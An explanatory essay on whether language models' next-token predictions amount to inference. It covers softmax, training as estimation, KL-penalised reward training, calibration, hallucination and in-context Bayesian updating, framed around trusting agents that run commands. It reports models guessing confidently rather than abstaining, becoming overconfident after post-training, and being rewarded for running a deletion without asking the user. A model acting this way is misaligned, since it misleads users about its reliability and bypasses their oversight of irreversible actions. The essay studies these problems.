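# Whether a language model's next-token predictions are inference, and what that means for letting it act

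## What a language model computes, and four meanings of "inference"

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Such models drive chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Companies also connect them to other software, so that what a model writes can run a command, change a file or alter a server's settings. Engineers call running a trained model "inference". Statisticians and philosophers use the word for something more demanding, drawing conclusions from evidence or premises, and people disagree over whether a language model does this. The disagreement matters in practice because people on both sides tend to decide from their answer whether a model should be allowed to act.

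### From text to the next token

A language model generates text in a loop. In Raschka's account of *autoregressive text generation*, the model produces one token, the token is added to the input, and the process repeats with the longer text. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It can be a whole word or, as Raschka notes, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) puts its typical size at 30,000 to 100,000 entries.

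The model works on the numbers, not the letters, which explains some odd gaps in what models can do. Krishnamurthy (2026) points out in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that a model that receives "apple" as one token has no direct representation of its five letters. The model can spell the word only if its training texts spelled things out.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes one score for every entry in its vocabulary. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that were set in training and stay fixed. Each layer recomputes the numbers that represent a token from a weighted mixture of the numbers for that token and the ones before it. This mechanism, called attention, lets a word far back in the text change the final scores. In an example from Kong and colleagues, friends meet in a bar, talk, and order a … "Beer" and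 "cocktail" are good continuations. A predictor that used only the last few words would have no information about the bar and could just as easily continue with "three course menu".

The scores can be any numbers at all, negative ones included, so the program needs a rule that turns them into probabilities. The usual rule is the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far.

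Krishnamurthy works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three tokens. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the third column below. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles every score before taking the exponential, so the exponentials become 54.6, 7.39 and 1.22, which add up to about 63.2.

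| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.659 | 0.864 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.242 | 0.117 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

(Krishnamurthy prints roughly 0.90 for "cat" at the lower temperature, but the formula gives 0.86.) The ranking is the same in both columns, but "cat" is 2.7 times as probable as "ball" at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as probable at 0.5. The model has learned nothing about dogs in between; its scores are identical, and only the temperature has changed. The 0.659 is the probability that the next piece of text is "cat", not the probability that some dog chased a cat.

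The program still has to pick a token. It can take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding all but the top few candidates. At temperature 1, about one sampling run in ten continues with "car", and at 0.5 about one in fifty. If the program draws "cat", it appends that token, and the model repeats the whole computation on four tokens instead of three. The program stops when the model emits a special end-of-text token, when the text reaches a maximum length, or when it meets some other stopping rule in the surrounding application.

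The weights do not change during this loop. Krishnamurthy notes that once generation starts, the user's prompt has no special status and is simply the first part of the sequence. The model's own output has no special status either, so a badly chosen token stays in the text and influences every later prediction. Krishnamurthy interprets some fabricated claims as the result of such early mistakes, from which the computation has no strong tendency to recover.

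### When the text is a command

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that a program carries out the model's outputs as actions. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a shorter definition in a workshop at the company's developer conference: "Agents are models using tools in a loop" (reported in Willison, 2025).

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The program around the model sends it the request and a list of tools, one of which runs commands on the user's machine. The model produces tokens in the way described above, and they spell the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as a command that lists folders by size. Temporal's *Basic agentic loop with Claude and tool calling* explains that the model returns the tool's name and parameters, and the surrounding software invokes the tool. The program then appends the listing to the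 sequence as text, and the model produces more tokens. After several rounds, these may spell a command that deletes a folder.

The model does the same kind of computation here as in the dog example. The program that executes the model's output turns a sentence about deleting into a deletion, and it is also the natural place for a check. PromptLayer's *how to build an anthropic agent loop* describes a five-step loop in which the application validates a tool call before carrying it out. The returned result matters too, because it brings in text that neither the user nor the model wrote. AI Hero's *building effective agents* quotes Anthropic's guide to building agents on gaining "ground truth from the environment" at each step.

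Anthropic reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use, and calls systems "workflows" when the programmer has set the path in advance. The distinction matters to engineers because a fixed path limits what can happen. But a workflow that ends in a deletion removes files just as an agent would, so the broader definition, which covers both, is better for questions of trust.

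### Four things the word can mean

Engineers use "inference" to mean simply running a model. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it, for large language models, as using a trained model to generate a response to a prompt, and adds that the word has a "somewhat different meaning in statistics". Charles University's *LLM Inference* slides make finer distinctions, applying "inference" to any use of a trained model on new data, "generation" to producing a sequence of tokens, and "decoding" to the algorithm that gets tokens out of the model's internal numbers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the goal as a search for the output y with the highest probability given an input x, Pr(y | x). Inference in this engineering sense requires only a trained model and a computer that calculates its output for some input. A language model therefore performs inference whenever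 it runs, whatever the quality of its output, and so does a spam filter that returns 0.72 for an email.

Statistical inference is drawing conclusions about a population or process from a sample, with a stated uncertainty. In *Statistical Inference*, Kyburg and Teng (2009) give the example of using what we know about some puppies to conclude something about all puppies. This step is "clearly risky and invalid" by the standards of deduction, but we must take it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) uses an example from the statistician R. A. Fisher to show where the stated uncertainty comes from. A lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she is right about five cups out of five. If she were guessing, the probability of that result would be 1/2⁵, about 3 per cent. This is below the customary limit of 5 per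 cent, so the statistician rejects the hypothesis that she is guessing, which is a conclusion about her ability beyond those five cups.

To make statistical inferences, a language model would have to output conclusions about the population its data were sampled from, with a measure of how far that sample might mislead. The softmax probabilities don't provide that measure. The figure 0.659 is part of the model's distribution over candidates for the next token, and has no margin of error attached. Training is a better candidate for statistical inference, since it fits the weights to a sample of text by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method. In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, Su (2025) classes language models as purely predictive by design, and contrasts them with inferential methods, which look for interpretable parameters and quantify uncertainty.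 He nevertheless argues that their dependence on data and the randomness of their output justify treating them as statistical models. Some people do not regard even statistics as inference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Bayesian updating uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of hypotheses when evidence arrives. Applied to the tea-tasting lady, it gives a probability that she has a skill, which Fisher's test does not. Suppose that before the test we give probability 1/3 to the hypothesis that she has a skill that makes her right three times in four, and 2/3 to the hypothesis that she guesses. Five correct answers have probability (3/4)⁵ if she has the skill and (1/2)⁵ if she guesses, so they are 7.6 times as probable if she has the skill. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:2 by 7.6 gives odds of 3.8:1, which raises the probability that she has the skill from 0.33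 to 0.79.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the rule into two norms. At any one time, the probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. When evidence comes in, every possibility it excludes must drop to zero, and the rest must grow by a common factor until they sum to 1 again, which preserves their ratios. To update in this sense, a language model would need probabilities for hypotheses, either in its internal numbers or recoverable from its outputs, and new text in the prompt would have to change them in the proportions Bayes' rule requires. Softmax makes the next-token probabilities non-negative and makes them sum to 1, but these are probabilities of tokens. Showing that the prompt changes the model's output is not enough,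 because the change could be in the wrong direction.

Reasoned inference is moving from premises to a conclusion because the premises support it. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, give the example of someone who has lost her keys. She reasons that they are either in her bag or in her jacket, and that they are not in her jacket, so they are in her bag. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, warns against confusing an argument, which is a set of propositions with one marked as the conclusion, with the process by which a person goes from believing some of those propositions to believing another. A language model can print the argument about the keys, and the dispute is over whether it carries out the process.

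Boghossian argues that inference takes more than one belief causing another. The thinker must also take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion for that reason. McHugh and Way think this condition is too demanding. Children and animals seem able to reason without having the concept of a reason. The thinker would also seem to have to infer that the premises support the conclusion, which threatens a regress.

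To infer in this fourth sense, a language model would need states that play the role of beliefs, and it would have to reach its conclusion because the premises support it, not because such wording usually follows wording like that of the premises. On Boghossian's view, it would also have to represent that support. Minds Online notes that some authors also apply "inference" to information processing below the level of the person. By that usage, a model would have to meet much weaker requirements.

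### How an argument slides

The sentence "The model ran inference on my files, so it has inferred that the folder is safe to delete" uses two meanings of "inference". The first half uses the engineer's meaning, which applies to any model that has been run. The second half uses the philosopher's, and means that the folder's safety follows from what the files contain and that the model reached this conclusion for that reason. The first claim doesn't support the second. People make the opposite mistake when they call a model "just a next-token predictor" and conclude that its outputs cannot be evidence of anything. A thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature, even though the thermometer draws no conclusions.

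Suppose an agent produces a command to delete a folder, and its user has to decide whether the program should execute it. She wants to know how likely the command is to be right and how much she could lose if it is wrong. If she also knew whether the model had performed an inference under each of the four meanings, would any of those answers help her decide how far to trust the model with the deletion?

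## Training as estimation: what the next-token probabilities are estimates of

Before relying on the probabilities behind a proposed command, the user needs to know what they are probabilities of. That depends mostly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Later stages change what the probabilities describe.

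### Fitting probabilities to texts

Pretraining reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, take its logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average over all N positions:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | the text before it)

A token that had probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one that had probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

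In statistics, maximum-likelihood estimation leads to the same formula. It chooses the parameters that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data as a whole. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-likelihood is −N times L. Since N is fixed, the weights that minimise cross-entropy also maximise likelihood.

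Suppose ten training texts contain the words "the server is", and seven continue with "up" and three with "down". The model's only free parameter here is p, the probability of "up". The likelihood of the ten continuations is p⁷(1 − p)³. The derivative of its logarithm is 7/p − 3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7, so the likelihood is highest there.

| p | Likelihood of the ten continuations | Average loss |
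|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.00222 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.00048 | 0.765 |

A real model can't set this number separately for each phrase, because it uses the same weights for every context. Its prediction after "the server is" also depends on what it learned from the text that follows "the database is" and many other phrases. This is how it can give a sensible probability after a phrase that never occurs in its training text.

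The 0.7 is a proportion of texts, and the user's server may be down whatever that proportion is. The texts aren't a random sample of servers either, since people tend to post when something breaks. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. More text of the same kind would make the model's estimate of the proportion in texts more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the proportion among servers or bananas.

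### Is the fit a statistical inference?

There is a good case that training is inference. It fits a sample by a standard method and yields a distribution that also covers texts outside the sample, and developers check that distribution on held-out text. Anyone who estimated a coin's bias this way would call it inference. Su also describes the "scaling laws", an empirical formula in which the loss falls as the model and its training data grow, towards a floor set by the unpredictability of language itself. The part of the loss that shrinks with more data behaves as estimation error should.

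The first objection to treating training as estimation is that the population is not clearly defined. A pollster can say which voters her sample represents and how she drew it, but developers collect what text they can get, then filter and mix it to suit their purposes. Su notes that even developers who release their models' weights almost never disclose the composition of the data. Wagner and Abend assume a single, persistent distribution that pretraining is meant to capture, but concede that this is probably an oversimplification because language keeps changing. Without a defined population and a sampling design, nobody can calculate how far off estimates from the sample might be.

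The output also has no standard error. With ten texts, the standard error of the estimated 0.7 is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 0.145, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.98. If seven thousand of ten thousand texts continued with "up", the interval would run from 0.69 to 0.71. The softmax output is 0.7 in both cases, so the user can't tell how many texts the estimate is based on.

A larger sample would fix that, but models with the same low loss could still behave differently on prompts outside the training distribution, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position*. They trained a small model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every string obeys two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model prompts that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa". These have probability zero in the training distribution,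 so the loss doesn't measure what the model predicts after them. The model still completed such prompts with matching counts in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models, one trained with an extra signal for matching the counts and the other with a signal against it, reached the same minimal test loss but matched the counts at very different rates.

Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that even an infinite amount of data does not single out one model. Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for the case where no prompt has a probability of exactly zero, which is arguably true of real text. Two models can be arbitrarily close in overall fit while only one of them can learn a task from examples in its prompt, because long prompts of that form are so rare that they hardly affect the loss.

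So training is statistical estimation, though of a population that nobody has defined well. When a prompt is far from anything in the training text, the model's output hardly counts as an estimate and depends on how the architecture and training procedure generalise. A session full of home-made scripts and odd folder names may well be such a case.

### Texts, answers and events

Even if a model fits a distribution perfectly, that distribution may not be the one the user wanted. Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time to separate three distributions that people routinely treat as one.

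The completion distribution describes how texts continue. After "the coin landed on", a pretrained model should give "heads" a probability equal to its share of the continuations in written text. If "heads" predominates in training data, as Wagner and Abend report, that share is well above 60 per cent. For illustration, we can take it to be 0.8.

The response distribution describes what to answer when someone asks for a prediction and marks it right or wrong. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, saying "heads" at random for 60 per cent of tosses is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time, while always saying "heads" is right 60 per cent of the time. The best policy therefore gives "heads" probability 1.

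The event distribution is set by the coin's actual probability, 0.6. A model's completions match this distribution only if the training texts were written by people who saw the tosses and accurately recorded every outcome.

The probability of "heads" cannot be 0.8, 1 and 0.6 at once, and training that moves it towards one of these values will generally move it away from another. Wagner and Abend find that researchers have overlooked this. An earlier study compared the word a model produces after "The keys to the cabinet" with its reply when asked which word is most likely to come next, and counted differences in the probabilities against the model. But a model that is simply continuing the text should give "are" a probability that matches how often it follows those words in text. When asked for the most likely next word, the model should give "are" a probability near 1 if that is the most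 common continuation. A good model would therefore show a gap between the two probabilities.

The same thing happens with the server. If the user asks for a one-word answer on whether it is up, and the evidence makes this 70 per cent likely, the most accurate policy is to answer "up" every time. The user would then see a token probability close to 1, even though the evidence supports only 0.7. Wagner and Abend think that, of the uses they discuss, only an explicit report, in which the model writes out a probability in words or figures, is meant to match the event distribution. The accuracy of the written probabilities then has to be measured.

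### What a reward does to the probabilities

In the usual first stage of post-training, developers collect instructions paired with good answers and minimise the same cross-entropy loss on them. This is still maximum likelihood estimation, but on a different sample, so the model now estimates how a helpful reply to a request would continue rather than how a web page would.

The next step uses rewards, and here the target is no longer the distribution of any sample. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Su gives the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r′)), where r and r′ are the two rewards. In another method, common for mathematics and code, a program checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. Either way, further training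 raises the average reward, often with a penalty for moving too far from the old model:

score = average reward − β × KL(new, old)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which distribution gets the highest score:

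new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent can either run a cleanup command or ask the user first. Before reward training, "run" has probability 0.2 and "ask" has 0.8. The rewards are 2 for "run" and 0 for "ask", which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters would prefer "run" 88 per cent of the time. With β = 1, "run" has weight 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and "ask" has weight 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The weights sum to 2.28, so training stops when the probability of "run" is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 0.65.

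| Probability of "run" | Average reward | KL from the old model | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that nothing scores higher than the distribution in the formula. It rewrites the score as a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and that distribution. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same.

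Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior, exp(reward / β) as the evidence, and the new model as the posterior. The arithmetic is the same as for the tea-tasting lady: prior odds of 1:4 for "run", multiplied by 7.39, give odds of 1.85:1. But her multiplier came from watching her taste five cups, while this one comes from a reward, without anyone looking at the folder. Korbak and colleagues take as evidence the assumption that the model is optimal by that reward. Their reading explains why the penalty keeps the model's output fluent and varied, and what developers are approximating. It does not make 0.65 a degree of belief that the command is safe.

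Before training on rewards, the model gave "run" a probability of 0.2, which was an estimate of how often texts of this kind continue with that word. The new probability, 0.65, combines the old frequencies with the new rewards, and the developer's choice of β determines how much the rewards count. It therefore measures neither how often such texts continue with "run" nor the share of raters who would prefer running, which is 88 per cent. With β = 4 the same rewards would have given 0.29, and with β = 0.5 they would have given 0.93, without anyone learning anything more about cleanup commands.

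Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that annotators agreed 68 per cent of the time in one well-known study and 72 per cent in another. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the Bayesian result describes the distribution that training converges to, and that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. An actual model is therefore only partway to the formula's distribution.

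Without the penalty, the option with the highest reward gets all the probability. "Run" goes to probability 1, and would do so even if the rewards were 2 and 1.99. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and list translation, summarisation and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen the resulting loss of fluency and variety. Under a right-or-wrong reward, an optimal solution gives wrong answers to the training questions no probability. If a question has two correct responses, any division of the probability between them gets the maximum reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it claims that any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single response. The paper also argues that this concentration of probability carries over to similar questions, where the favoured answer may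 be wrong.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. Calibration is especially useful to users because it would let them treat a probability of 0.7 as a seven in ten chance of being right.

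Pretraining tends to produce calibration because correcting miscalibration lowers the loss. Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to its preferred answers on some class of questions, and they are right 60 per cent of the time. If each question has two possible answers, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 across the class would cut this to 0.673. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained to minimise loss should make such easy improvements, and proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this type remain. That pretraining finds all the easy ones is an assumption, though a plausible one.

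A model's next-token probabilities can be well calibrated without its confidence in an answer being well calibrated, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" each get only part of that answer's probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled many responses to each question at temperature 1, used another language model to reduce each response to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Models with instruction post-training were not, and neither were pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

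Their explanation for the failure with written reasoning is that a model can adjust the probability of an answer only if it can easily compute, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a sum that takes a page of working.

The loss of calibration in post-training has been visible since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar result. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with rewards for correct mathematics and tested it on problems from a 2024 competition. The model got better at mathematics, but its mean confidence rose by more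 than its results justified, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Wagner and Abend expect findings of this kind. They argue that a model whose answers are marked right or wrong should put its probability on the best answer, so its token probabilities will not track its accuracy. They are right that this need not be a defect in the answers, but the user still loses the ability to use those probabilities to estimate whether an answer is correct, and after post-training has to find another estimate.

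The obvious place to look is the confidence a model states in writing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models' written confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. It also finds that such models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), written confidence clusters at a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training aimed at calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that written confidence responds little to difficulty. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, the success rate fell by 39.1 per cent, while mean stated confidence fell by only 9.7 per cent.

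Developers can train for calibration, then, but they have to do it deliberately, and the method matters. Ma and colleagues compared two methods that add a calibration term to the reward for correctness, and both improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five sets of mathematics problems, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while remaining about as accurate as training on correctness alone. This is progress on problems with checkable answers, but agents' confidence in their own success at longer tasks needs to be measured separately.

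### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident falsehoods to both stages of training. They first consider pretraining on text that contains no errors. Any language model can be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability and invalid otherwise. They prove that when the possible errors far outnumber the valid statements, a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. Spelling has patterns, so the classifier does well and the model rarely misspells. Birthdays have no pattern, so if a person's birthday is not in the data, the classifier cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

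How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. A model that has matched the style of the text will also produce dates for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen, because sentences about birthdays contain dates.

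Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that all models must hallucinate. A program that looks up answers in a table and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of text. Su finds the result insightful but its assumptions highly stylised. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Both versions measure a model against its texts, so they measure its accuracy about the world only to the extent that the texts represent the world.

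Wagner and Abend object that the earlier theory assumes that calibration is appropriate when a model generates answers. Kalai's group has since moved closer to their view. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, says that a post-trained model should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. Such a model should say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training texts.

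Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models often guess instead of admitting uncertainty because of how tests are marked. Most tests award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit at most. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores changes to software by whether they pass a set of tests. An agent that stopped to ask a question would score 0. A developer who based a reward on the same marking would give "ask" 0 and "run" a higher reward, whatever the raters thought.

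Their remedy is to state in the question the penalty for a wrong answer. If the instructions say to answer only when more than 90 per cent confident, a wrong answer loses 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points, a right answer gains 1, and abstaining scores 0. At 80 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better. At 95 per cent, it is 0.5, so answering is better.

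For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, which generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. With ordinary questions, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would leave it out. On the same questions, with one point deducted for each error, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question.

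## Reading the prompt as evidence: does the model update as Bayes' rule requires?

Training ends before the user types anything, so a model can get information about her folders only from the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 puts the most probability on "Polish", although nobody explicitly trained it to learn from examples. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model adjusts to examples in its prompt with no change to its weights.

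The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. If they are right, a prompt changes a model's predictions the way five correct cups changed the probability that the lady could taste the difference.

### A hidden task behind the examples

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that the sentences of a document have something in common. A Wikipedia biography typically moves from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to pick up what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden feature a concept. A list of names and nationalities is evidence for the biography concept, and the model's prediction averages over all the concepts the text might have:

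p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The posterior predictive distribution is the average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability, which is its probability given the prompt.

Suppose the hidden concept is one of two coins. The first lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Before any tosses, the two are equally likely. The prompt shows heads, heads, tails.

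| | First coin | Second coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of H, H, T | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
| Posterior probability | 0.128 / 0.160 = 0.8 | 0.032 / 0.160 = 0.2 |
| Posterior × probability of heads | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The last row adds up to 0.68, the probability that the next toss lands heads. An observer of a language model sees only this final number, not whether anything inside the model corresponds to the two coins, so most tests of the hypothesis use the model's forecasts.

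Xie and colleagues prove that a model can learn a task this way, assuming that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models and that the language model fits that mixture exactly. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. Prompts don't look like the training documents, since no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The model's predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that the right concept is among those in the training distribution and that each example carries more information about it than the unnatural joins between examples obscure.

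They also built a small artificial dataset to accompany the theory. Networks trained on it learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the data having hidden concepts. The order of the examples also affected the results, as it does in large models. This is consistent with their theory, since the order of sentences in a document carries information, but the effect is a problem for anyone who wants the model to treat the examples as separate, equally relevant pieces of evidence.

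### Imagining the next toss

A model can fail to be Bayesian even if each of its forecasts looks reasonable. One test is to have the model generate data itself. Suppose the prompt contains the tosses heads, heads, tails, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.68. It samples the fourth toss from that forecast, then forecasts the fifth. The sampled toss contains no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's probability of heads on the fifth toss should still be 0.68 on average.

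For the exact calculation, it doesn't. If the invented toss is heads, the odds on the first coin go from 4:1 to 16:1, and the forecast rises to 0.765. If it is tails, the odds fall to 1:1 and the forecast drops to 0.5. The average is

0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its expected change is zero, but one direction can be more likely than the other. Here the forecast is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be about twice as large. *Martingale Score* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the property when it says that the direction of a Bayesian's next update cannot be predicted from her current belief.

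The order of the tosses doesn't matter to the calculation either. HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 0.08 under the two-coin model, and all three lead to the forecast 0.68. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. A theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, a predictor's forecasts make an endless sequence exchangeable exactly when they match those of someone who has a prior over hidden coins and updates it by Bayes' rule. Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so a predictor without it cannot be updating in this way, whatever its prior.

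This makes the martingale property useful for testing language models, whose priors nobody knows. But it applies only to data whose order doesn't matter, which is true of coin tosses but usually not of server logs. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this condition, called exchangeability, is an assumption about the process that produced the data, not about the network.

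### Models that drift on their own output

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial to show why it can matter how a model responds to data it has invented. A company has results for the first 50 of 100 patients and wants to know whether to stop the trial early. It gives those results to a language model and has it generate the other 50, many times over. If the model's forecasts drift as it reads its own invented results, the company's answer will depend on how many patients the model generated first. Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucination".

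Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of data and had it continue the list many times. They then computed statistics on these continuations and compared them with the range that an exact Bayesian calculation would produce.

| Data | Examples given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, heads probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
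| The same | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | Departures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian forecasts for normal data in other settings. On the coin tosses, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be responsible, which would fit the loss of calibration that other researchers have measured after post-training.

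A Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin should roughly halve with four times as many tosses. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

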